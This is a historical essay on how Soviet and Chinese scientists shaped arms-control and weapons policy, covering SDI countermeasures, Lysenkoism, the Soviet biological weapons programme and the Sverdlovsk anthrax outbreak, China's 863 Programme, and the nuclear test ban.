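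Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for proposals to counter SDI. In July 1987 the military and the defence industry presented programmes to help Soviet missiles get through American defences and programmes to attack American satellites. Most of the projects used proven technology and were fairly cheap. According to Podvig, they gave the leadership the confidence to go ahead with arms reductions without first settling the argument over SDI.

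This looks a lot like the asymmetric response that the committee had recommended three years earlier. But engineers on both sides had long discussed countermeasures, and some of the Soviet projects dated from 1984 or earlier. The scientists may have persuaded Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures existed, while the defence industry supplied them. In Podvig's view, arms talks between the two governments were just as important, because they gave the leadership an alternative to an arms race. He agrees with the scientists that SDI did not force Soviet concessions, and thinks it mostly got in the way of arms control.

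The cheap response was still a weapons programme, and it included a gliding warhead that could evade defences. The Soviet Union tested the warhead twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004. The Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to end work on an improved anti-satellite system, but the industry blocked these attempts and the system entered service in April 1991.

A rival account credits Sakharov with the change. Brezhnev's government had sent him into internal exile in 1980, and Gorbachev released him in December 1986. At a forum in Moscow two months later, with Gorbachev present, Sakharov argued that the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to SDI. Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, made the same case to Gorbachev in a memo that month. Within weeks Gorbachev had separated SDI from the talks on intermediate-range missiles, and in December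 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating them.

Westwick doubts that Sakharov, who had just returned from exile and had been out of weapons work since 1968, could have reversed national policy alone, despite the striking timing. Soviet negotiators kept linking SDI to the separate talks on long-range weapons until 1989. Westwick gives more weight to Gorbachev's political position, which was weak until he cleared out the Defence Ministry in 1987 and reshaped the Politburo in 1988. On this account, the scientists' advice had been available for years before Gorbachev was strong enough to follow it.

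The documents have their own bias towards the defence industry, because an official who dealt with it would have kept its proposals on file but would have had no record of a private conversation between Velikhov and Gorbachev. Podvig is not hostile to the scientists, though. His study appeared in *Science & Global Security*, a journal that von Hippel and Sagdeev helped to found, and von Hippel gave him comments on it. That makes the mismatch over the July 1985 decision harder to dismiss.

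### Opening secret sites to Americans

After the seismic stations, Velikhov used glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, to show Americans other secret places. In 1987 he and Cochran took three members of Congress, with aides and journalists, to a giant radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, because a radar deep inland could help guide a missile defence. The visitors saw that the radar had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions and that its wavelength was too long for directing a battle. They concluded that it was an early-warning radar, which the treaty still banned that far inland. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation and the government began to tear the radar down. Washington had complained about the radar for years, so the visit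 probably helped mainly by making the facts harder to dispute.

Velikhov also wanted to open to visitors a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, which the Pentagon had described as part of a Soviet Star Wars. The authorities refused in 1987 and agreed in 1989. The visitors, who included von Hippel, found one 20-kilowatt laser and a set of others with a total output of about 100 watts, while the United States was testing a one-megawatt laser. When they showed photographs to American weapons scientists, one of the scientists exclaimed "Toys!" The government's openness was limited, however, as it was still hiding an illegal biological weapons programme.

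The Soviet government and its scientists wanted the same thing from the Black Sea experiment of 5 July 1989. American ships carried nuclear cruise missiles that could reach Moscow from the seas around Europe, and Soviet negotiators wanted to limit them. The Americans replied that no inspector could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without intrusive checks. With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov borrowed the cruiser *Slava* for a day, with a nuclear-armed missile in one launcher, and invited Cochran and other Americans to bring detectors.

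The plutonium in a warhead contains a little plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split spontaneously and release neutrons. A Soviet helicopter carrying a large neutron detector picked up these neutrons from up to 70 metres away. At 30 metres, the signal from a single missile was eight standard deviations above the background, so there was almost no chance of a false alarm. Americans on the ship identified the warhead from its gamma rays. Soviet and American scientists had worked out much of the theory together, and the archive of *Science & Global Security* includes a 1990 paper, "Detecting nuclear warheads", by three Americans and four Soviets.

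A 1989 test showed that a detector on a helicopter could find a nuclear warhead aboard a ship, but the negotiators did not use the method. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons contained no verified limit on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The United States accepted a separate ceiling of 880 such missiles for each country, a political promise that nobody would check. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush withdrew these missiles from ships and submarines. Fear of losing control of Soviet weapons is a more likely reason for the withdrawal than the 1989 test.

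An idea raised at a workshop in Washington in October 1991 is easier to trace to policy. American arms-control groups had organised the workshop with a Soviet diplomat, and there Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff suggested that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov liked the idea and soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads, and the fuel met about half the needs of American reactors. The proposal was easier to accept than anything Sakharov had put to Khrushchev because it brought in about $17 billion for a country in a deep depression.

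## Soviet biologists: the ban on genetics and the secret weapons programme

Soviet leaders ignored their physicists' advice for years at a time, but they never doubted that they needed physicists. Biologists lacked that protection, and the state suppressed genetics, the foundation of their science, from 1948 to 1964. A few years later, a biochemist secured enormous funding for his field by offering the leadership a new kind of weapon.

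### Lysenko and the August 1948 session

In the 1920s foreign geneticists came to work in the Soviet Union. The country's leading plant scientist, Nikolai Vavilov, had collected seeds in about 50 countries and ran a national network of breeding stations. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a peasant family, promised faster results. He claimed that yields would rise sharply if farmers chilled the seeds of winter wheat and sowed them in spring. He also believed that the plants would pass the change on to their descendants, which geneticists already knew to be false. In 1929 several specialists called the chilling method promising but advised thorough tests. The government ignored their advice and in 1931 ordered farms to adopt the method immediately.

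Lysenko promised quick results when the Soviet Union urgently needed food, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms, harvests had collapsed, and millions were starving. Geneticists said they could produce new crop varieties in four or five years, and Lysenko said he needed two or three. By 1935 his method had turned out to be laborious and sometimes harmful. He blamed enemies, which appealed to Stalin. Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Lysenko became its president in 1938. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

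Biologists went on teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko for another five years, and in the spring of 1948 they seemed to be winning. According to *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 1996), party officials quietly encouraged the critics, and Yuri Zhdanov, who supervised science for the Central Committee, joined them. Lysenko complained to Stalin about Zhdanov, and the campaign against Lysenko collapsed. Borinskaya and colleagues doubt that the geneticists ever had a chance. Stalin believed that living things inherit traits their parents acquired, and he had promised Lysenko the party's support the previous October. On either account, the support of the party's science supervisor did not help the geneticists once Stalin disagreed.

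Stalin reviewed Lysenko's speech before the agricultural academy met on 31 July. Lysenko had kept the preparations secret, so most of his critics were absent. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics, and one of them pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. At the end Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report, so disagreeing with him now meant disagreeing with the party. Three of the eight recanted immediately. Only Joseph Rapoport never did, and the party expelled him. Officials then dismissed or demoted several thousand people and destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains.

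### Why physicists escaped

Physicists at Moscow University saw a chance to move in a similar way against their rivals in the Academy of Sciences, who controlled the journals and most of the privileges. They accused leading academicians of philosophical idealism and, as an anti-Semitic campaign gathered pace, of lacking patriotism. A committee met 41 times to prepare a 600-person conference for March 1949. It drafted a resolution condemning several prominent physicists, including the future Nobel laureate Lev Landau, but the conference never took place.

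Physicists like to tell a story about why Soviet physics escaped a purge. In the story, Beria proposed one, Kurchatov told him that the atomic bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics, and Beria or Stalin called it off. Landau joked that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. David Holloway accepts the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) and concludes that the bomb saved "a small island of intellectual autonomy" in Soviet life.

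Kojevnikov found no document to support the story and doubts it for several reasons. Nobody could safely argue, even in private, that correct philosophy might damage correct physics. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb, so he had less standing than he had later. The party's Secretariat made the decision, and there is no evidence that Stalin or Beria took part. Kojevnikov thinks that Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences and Nikolai's brother, stopped the conference by bureaucratic manoeuvre. In April the minister of higher education proposed a new date, this time without Vavilov's signature. The party's propaganda chief recommended postponing the conference without naming a date, the Secretariat agreed, and the matter lapsed. The postponement is on record, but Vavilov's part in it is inferred from his missing signature and his probable presence at the meeting.

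The bomb project may have protected physicists even if Kurchatov never spoke up for them. Kojevnikov himself notes that the attacks did not touch anyone who worked on it. The Independent's *Obituary* of the weapons designer Yuli Khariton describes him as one of the few people who could telephone Beria and stop a colleague's exile by saying he needed the man. No geneticist could do the same. Physics was also in less danger than genetics, because the planned resolution would have changed who ran the field without banning any theory.

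### Who ended the ban on genetics?

Stalin died in 1953, but Khrushchev also believed Lysenko's promises. In October 1955 three biologists organised a 21-page appeal to the party leadership against Lysenko's domination of biology. More than 300 scientists signed what became known as the Letter of Three Hundred. The signers included Landau, Khariton and other physicists, whom Khrushchev could not dismiss as easily as he could biologists.

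Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's personal adviser on farming, and criticising him remained dangerous. Genetics began to recover in places he did not control. Physics institutes opened genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957, and the Academy of Sciences founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk. In 1963 a Leningrad geneticist published the country's first genetics textbook since the ban.

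In June 1964 the Academy of Sciences considered Nikolai Nuzhdin, one of Lysenko's closest allies, for full membership. Sakharov and others spoke against him, and the academicians rejected him by a wide margin in a secret ballot. Khrushchev was furious and reportedly threatened to disband the Academy. In October his colleagues removed him from power, mostly for reasons unrelated to biology. Lysenko lost the government's support, and genetics returned to schools and universities.

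The change of leader ended the ban. Nine years earlier, some of the country's most valuable scientists had told Khrushchev that Lysenko was wrong, but Lysenko had kept his access. The vote on Nuzhdin blocked one promotion and changed no policy. Hungary began to undo Lysenko's influence in 1953, and Poland's press dropped his doctrine after 1956. Neither country had bomb designers to plead for its geneticists, which also suggests that scientists' prestige was not decisive. The Soviet scientists' contribution was to have laboratories, trained people and a textbook ready when the politics changed.

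Soviet biology recovered slowly even then. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and an unspoken ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. In the early 1970s, when American researchers were learning to cut and recombine DNA, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology.

### Ovchinnikov and the new biological weapons

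Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted protein chemist and an enthusiastic party member, wanted to close that gap. He became a full academician in 1970 at about 36 and later a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. In the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, specialists in biological weapons, reconstructed Ovchinnikov's role in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, focuses on the decision behind the programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's main source on Ovchinnikov's role is Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a weapons institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, urging it to use the new techniques to develop biological weapons. He reportedly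 modelled the letter on one a physicist had sent Stalin proposing an atomic bomb. Colleagues also credited him with saying that the leadership would not pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

Pasechnik had not read the memorandum and had only heard about it from friends, and Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal. The Soviet records are still secret. Almost all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate, but none of them had clearance to know how the leadership decided. There is therefore good evidence that he was seen as influential, but few documents to confirm that he was.

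The decision also had other causes. The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since 1928, and a secret decree of August 1967 had already called for preparations to match an American programme. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the Soviet programme, had championed biological weapons for decades. The armed forces tended to copy any new American technology, and their intelligence service habitually exaggerated what the Americans were doing.

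American agencies encouraged the exaggeration by telling Moscow, through a double agent, that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons after President Nixon had renounced them in November 1969. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested that this may have caused a large expansion of work on anthrax, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). But in written testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not lead Moscow to break the treaty. He also noted that Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but this is weak evidence because the papers he had seen date from 1986 onwards.

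Ovchinnikov probably made the most difference by giving a struggling programme a new purpose. By the late 1960s it was producing so little that, according to one of its scientists, commanders considered closing it. Many thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Zilinskas argues that Smirnov could not have revived it alone, because few of the people who shaped military policy listened to his small group. Leonid Brezhnev, who left military detail to the generals but valued new technology, listened to Ovchinnikov. Once a Soviet leader had made his preference known, officials told one another that "there is an opinion" and carried it out without argument. This was the advantage of the centralised state that Evangelista described, but here it helped a scientist make the world more dangerous.

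The leadership approved the expansion at the end of 1971. On 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the text the superpowers negotiated left out both. The convention came into force in 1975, making the Soviet programme illegal.

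The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian but reported to the Defence Ministry. At least seven or eight factories were ready for wartime and could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them. But according to Leitenberg, the stockpiles still consisted of ordinary strains, despite nearly two decades of genetic engineering.

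Civilian biology benefited almost immediately. The secret order of 1971 dealt with weapons, and a public one in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Five institutes of the Academy of Sciences, including Ovchinnikov's own, had leading roles in the work. His successor as director has praised the work's generous funding, though he describes its purpose as protecting the country from biological threats. According to the Guardian's obituary of Pasechnik (2001), the Defence Ministry offered him an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, ostensibly to compete with Western basic research. He realised what the laboratory was for only after it was running.

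Several former colleagues told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted money and power to distribute among scientists he favoured. If so, Lysenko's legacy helped to produce the weapons programme, because the ban on genetics had left biology needing large sums to catch up, and physicists had shown that the state would fund weapons research. Secrecy then kept other scientists from objecting. American and Soviet physicists could argue about missile defences at conferences, but few Soviet biologists knew that the biological weapons programme existed.

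### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and the tainted-meat story

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory and production site in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. People who had worked in the programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent. Residents began to fall ill two days later, and new cases appeared for nearly six weeks. In 1980 Soviet journals attributed the outbreak to people eating or handling meat from infected animals.

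American intelligence agencies concluded that the military had accidentally released anthrax spores. According to declassified documents collected in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review the evidence. Meselson, who had long campaigned against biological weapons, was sceptical for several reasons. The agencies relied largely on second-hand reports, and anthrax had infected animals around Sverdlovsk since before the revolution. Most experts also thought that anyone who inhaled spores would fall ill within days, which made six weeks of cases hard to explain. The agencies supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle that the cloud had also infected.

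Meselson kept asking to visit the city, and in 1986 Soviet officials let him meet four physicians in Moscow who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them came to the United States in April 1988 and presented their findings in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson called their account "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

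Meselson was wrong, and he led the team that proved it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia let the investigators into the city in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a list of 68 dead that the government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. They checked it against gravestones, notes from 42 autopsies and interviews in people's homes. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The Soviet doctors' figure of 64 deaths was almost right, but their explanation was false.

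The team then worked out where 66 of the patients, living and dead, had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty had been inside a strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who neither lived nor worked in the area had attended army reserve classes there, going home each evening. The classes began on the morning of 2 April, so these patients could not have breathed the spores before then. Weather records from the local airport showed that, between the start of the classes and the first illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April. It blew from that direction in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month.

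Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. The earliest animal death with a documented diagnosis was on 5 April, after people had begun to fall ill. If contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, the animals would have died first. Researchers had also rediscovered studies from the 1950s indicating that inhaled spores could take weeks to cause disease, so a single cloud could have caused the late cases.

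The Soviet physicians may have believed some of what they said in 1988. One of the four who met Meselson in Moscow, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated patients in intensive care and later co-authored the study that disproved the official story. Guillemin (2002) argues in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis* that a government that conceals an outbreak misinforms its doctors as well as the public. If that happened here, the physicians could have given the Americans a false account in good faith.

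The visits of 1992 and 1993 succeeded because the investigators could gather evidence that the Soviet state had not selected for them. They chose whom to interview and got the wind data from an archive in Colorado. The American seismologists in Kazakhstan had a similar advantage because they brought their own instruments. In 1988 the Americans had only a presentation to judge. Scientific contacts eventually helped with verification, because Meselson's persistence and relationships put a competent team in place when the country opened. But the country opened because the government had changed, 13 years after the accident.

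Even the 1994 study could not show that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that a laboratory doing permitted defensive research might have held. American weapons experts estimated that pounds of spores had escaped, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who had emigrated, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

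Western governments learned most about the wider programme from Pasechnik's defection. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed, even while his government was showing American physicists its lasers and missiles. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and that September Russia agreed to let foreign inspectors into the military's laboratories. Talks on how to carry out the inspections had broken down by 1996, and the laboratories were still closed when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

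## Chinese weapons scientists, the 863 research programme and the nuclear test ban

In March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's top leader, asking for a state research programme in advanced technology. Like Ovchinnikov in the Soviet Union, they wanted large sums for science, but they did not have to offer a new weapon to get the money. Deng agreed within two days. The same year a group of nuclear weapons designers reached him by a similar route to ask for faster testing, and they also got what they asked for. China carried out its last declared nuclear test in 1996 and then signed the treaty banning such tests.

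### The letter to Deng Xiaoping

Wang Daheng, an optics specialist, drafted the letter. His co-signers were Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist who had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb; Chen Fangyun, an electronics specialist; and Yang Jiachi, an expert on spacecraft and automatic control. According to Liu Zhaohui's *863计划* (2019), an article in the magazine Xinmin Weekly, they spent more than a month revising it and sent it on 3 March. They were alarmed by rival programmes abroad, including the United States' Strategic Defense Initiative, the European governments' joint research programme Eureka, and Japan's ten-year science policy.

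Ray (2015) reports that Wang Daheng gave the letter to Zhang Hong, a former office mate who had married Deng's daughter, instead of sending it through a ministry. Ray's book, *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, is a history of China's neutron bomb that draws on Chinese memoirs and biographies. On 5 March Deng wrote on the letter that the matter needed a quick decision and no delay. Leaders use handwritten instructions of this kind, called *pishi*, to tell the bureaucracy to act.

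Deng also wanted experts to discuss the proposal. Specialists and officials, including the missile scientist Song Jian, turned it into a plan over the following months, and the government made the plan public on 18 November. The plan covered biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and advanced materials. The 863 Programme took its name from the year and month of the letter. It ran through three five-year plans with about 11 billion yuan of state money, according to the encyclopedia entry *Program 863*, and in 2016 the government merged it into a larger research fund.

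This case is better documented than most claims of scientific influence. The letter, the courier, the leader's comment and the resulting programme are all on record, and China's Ministry of Science and Technology credits the four scientists by name in *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*. The scientists put an issue on the agenda, shaped the plan and changed what the state paid for.

But it was an easy request to grant. Deng had called science a productive force in 1978 and made it central to his plans for modernising the country. In 1985 he had predicted 10 to 15 years of peace, and he was cutting the army by a million soldiers and moving resources into technology and civilian industry. He also disliked letting rivals get ahead. On a visit to the nuclear weapons academy in 1966 he had told the staff, "What others have already done, we also must do." The four scientists were asking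 him to do more of something he already believed in, and nobody had to admit a mistake or give up a weapon. Any ministry with laboratories stood to gain. Sakharov, by contrast, had asked Khrushchev to forgo tests that Khrushchev wanted.

Deng would probably have funded some research of this kind without the letter. The scientists probably influenced when the money came and which fields received it.

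### Testing faster before a ban

When the four wrote to Deng, China had not tested a nuclear weapon since December 1984. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in 1985 and was pressing the United States to agree to a ban. Chinese weapons designers, unlike Soviet physicists, feared he would succeed. They had spent about ten years working on warheads small enough for mobile missiles. The 1984 test had shown that their principles worked, but they did not yet have finished designs. Their strongest supporters in the leadership had retired in September 1985.

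In 1986, Deng Jiaxian, a physicist who had directed the weapons academy, was dying of cancer. He called two colleagues, Yu Min and Hu Side, to his hospital bed, and together they wrote a report to the party's Central Committee. They warned that the other nuclear powers might soon have no need to test, and that political pressure could then lead to a ban. They recommended that China speed up its tests and complete a small warhead first. According to Ray, they used personal connections to get the report directly to Deng Xiaoping, who was not related to Deng Jiaxian. The Central Committee approved the report and provided the money, and tests resumed on 5 June 1987.

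Most of this comes from biographies that appeared after 2000, when Chinese weapons scientists had reason to stress their own achievements. Still, the report contained a specific request, and the government carried it out. Its forecast of a test ban was also right, though the ban took ten years. In 1958 Sakharov had proposed ways for the Soviet Union to keep a reliable arsenal without testing, whereas Deng Jiaxian's group accepted that tests would end and wanted to finish their work first.

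The designers had much less success when they tried to refuse a weapon. In 1977 China's leaders became interested in the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does less damage by blast. Several designers objected that it had little military use and would delay the smaller warheads. Yu Min, who had to lead the theoretical work, had been offered a post elsewhere but concluded the leadership would not let him go. The designers made the best of the order by working on problems that the neutron bomb and the smaller warheads had in common.

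In 1988 Liu Huaqiu, who had worked on the neutron bomb's tests, argued that China did not need the weapon in a Chinese military magazine article titled "Does China Need the Neutron Bomb?" He wrote that the bomb contradicted China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, cost too much, and suited crowded Europe better than the sparsely populated Soviet border. He recommended mastering the technology and holding it in reserve. China tested the bomb that September and, as far as outsiders know, never deployed it.

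The outcome matches Liu's advice, but he may only have agreed with decisions already under way. General Zhang Aiping, the weapon's main champion, had retired, and Deng wanted to spend less on the military. In *The Bomb is Back*, Zhao (2026) attributes the restraint to Deng and like-minded officials, who also cancelled two types of tactical warhead.

### Weapons scientists take up arms control

During the same years, some of the weapons designers became China's main technical experts on arms control. Most worked for the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons in Mianyang, Sichuan, or for its theoretical institute in Beijing. Du Xiangwan, a vice-president of the academy, represented China at Pugwash seminars. Hu Side, who had helped write the 1986 report, ran the Beijing institute and became head of the academy in 1994. He later organised conferences on nuclear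 policy every two years with a European-based group. Sun Xiangli earned a master's degree at the institute, held a visiting post at Stanford, and now directs the academy's arms-control research.

These scientists also met regularly with the US National Academy of Sciences' committee on arms control, through the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. The talks were track 2 diplomacy, but the Chinese side included warhead designers who could report to the officials who ordered the warheads. The Soviet delegates to Pugwash had rarely been so closely involved with the weapons.

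Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes many of these contacts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had quietly worked with the weapons programme, was the go-between. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former head of Los Alamos, to visit China's test site at Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home for Los Alamos. According to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2026), what American visitors learned about the tunnels' geology and depth later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

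In Beijing in March 1994, Du told Hecker he was certain that China would sign a test ban, but only after a few more tests. When Hecker visited Mianyang that October, his hosts said they were already planning how to maintain their weapons without testing, much as the Americans were. Hecker learned only later that the academy had set off a nuclear explosion at Lop Nur during his visit. Du's forecast was right, so the scientists evidently knew what their leaders intended. It is unclear from Hecker's account whether the scientists had helped persuade those leaders.

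### Why China signed

China promised on 5 October 1993 to help conclude a test-ban treaty no later than 1996. That same month it resumed nuclear testing after an unannounced pause of more than a year. It kept testing while the United States and Russia refrained, and carried out its 45th or 46th test (counts differ) on 29 July 1996. On 24 September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but has not ratified it.

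In a January 1996 article, "Learning versus Adaptation", the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked which of the two better described changes in Chinese arms-control policy. In his terms, a government learns when its leaders change their beliefs about what makes the country secure. It adapts when it changes its behaviour but keeps the same goals. Johnston thought Chinese policy up to then looked more like adaptation.

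There is some evidence of learning. China accepted a ban that left it with far less test data than the United States, which had conducted 1,054 tests, or the Soviet Union, with 715. The weapons academy also adopted the American method of replacing tests with computer models and laboratory experiments. But this was a way to maintain nuclear weapons, and scientists could adopt it without any leaders changing their views on security. China's conduct in the negotiations also suggests adaptation. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, notes that China held out for protection against the abuse of on-site inspections and for the treaty to take effect only when every country capable of testing had joined. There is no known record of a foreign scientist's argument changing a Chinese leader's mind on the ban.

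The evidence that China was waiting to complete its warheads is much stronger. The designers had asked for this in 1986, and Du predicted it in 1994. That October, officials in Beijing told reporters that China needed tests to close the technological gap with the other nuclear powers (Los Angeles Times, 1994). In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025), Hui Zhang reconstructs the purpose of each test from Chinese sources. He found that the explosion during Hecker's visit demonstrated principles for a lighter generation of warheads, and that the final test, in July 1996, showed that a warhead with explosives less likely to go off by accident worked.

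China had finished its warhead designs, which explains why it signed the test ban in 1996 and not in 1993, but not why it signed at all. A government that cared only about its weapons would have kept testing, since more data would have allowed better warheads. Hecker considers the shortage of test data the greatest limitation on China's arsenal even now.

Concern for China's image and economy could be the missing reason. China was the last of the five established nuclear powers to stop testing, and The Independent reported international condemnation of its June 1996 test, even though Beijing had promised to do only one more. The Stanford report lists among China's motives a wish to keep up with world trends and the need for a peaceful setting to develop the economy. It also cites China's support for the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons. The same phrase appears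 in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996), so the report partly restates the official position. China also endured three years of criticism to complete its test series, and it would have stopped sooner if image had mattered most.

Most likely, China's leaders signed because refusing would have hurt them diplomatically and might have disturbed the economy, and they chose a date that suited the weapons programme. The scientists' clearest contribution was the 1986 report, whose advice to test faster probably made it easier for China to stop testing later. Without the tests that followed the report, China would have come to the final negotiations with no proven small warhead, and the armed forces would have had a better case against the treaty.

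### The Cox Report

By the late 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories had begun to work together. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) dates the start to a State Department request in July 1994, while Hecker stresses the preceding decade of contact between scientists. Washington limited the work to low-risk subjects, mainly how to guard and account for nuclear material, and in June 1998 the two sides jointly demonstrated equipment for this in Beijing. The American laboratories hoped to move on to verifying the test ban and then to the safety of the weapons themselves. They suspected that an accidental blast at a single point in a Chinese warhead's explosives could set off a nuclear explosion.

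That same month the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. The committee soon widened its inquiry to nuclear weapons. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held secret information on seven American warheads, including the W88, the most advanced. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* reports that members of both parties approved the committee's report unanimously and that a declassified version came out in May 1999. The committee concluded that China had stolen the designs and could use them in its next missiles. Press reports had already pointed to Los Alamos, which dismissed a Taiwan-born scientist, Wen Ho Lee. He spent months in solitary confinement and eventually pleaded guilty to one count of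 mishandling secret data, but prosecutors never charged him with spying.

The espionage was real, but its importance remains in dispute. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified design information and had probably saved time as a result, but thought China had more likely used it to guide its own work than to copy American warheads. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, found factual errors and unwarranted conclusions in the committee's own report, though Panofsky had spent decades building scientific ties with China and was hardly neutral. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, still defends the committee, pointing out that Hui Zhang's history stops in 1996 and so cannot show whether stolen computer codes helped China afterwards.

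The Jeremiah panel had also urged the government to weigh the benefits of laboratory contacts as well as the risks. Instead, Congress and government agencies strongly discouraged these contacts, and China broke off all contact with the American laboratories.

In 2004 Hu Side wanted to resume the exchange, but Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of Chinese weapons research, first required a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu told Hecker that Qian would not give way because Chinese media had spread the accusations, and much of the public had concluded that the country's celebrated weapons scientists had merely copied stolen plans. Even the scientists' relatives and friends seemed to believe it. The dispute had humiliated the people in China who most wanted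 the exchange.

The academy talks continued throughout, as did meetings with American universities. Hecker, who had moved to Stanford, used them to argue that China should take nuclear terrorism seriously. His Chinese colleagues at first considered it a foreign problem, but by his account they changed their minds after several visits and workshops. The September 2001 attacks and the approaching 2008 Beijing Olympics probably also helped persuade them. Before the Games, Chinese agencies and American laboratories improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. From 2013 China restricted its scientists' foreign travel, so most of the Stanford workshops took place in Beijing. The academy also continued the cooperation with Russian weapons laboratories that it had begun in 1992.

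The lost work on verification might have been useful in February 2026, when a senior American official accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless. The organisation that monitors the test ban had recorded two tiny seismic events near Lop Nur that day, but said they were too small for it to identify their cause confidently.

### A growing arsenal and fewer public doubts

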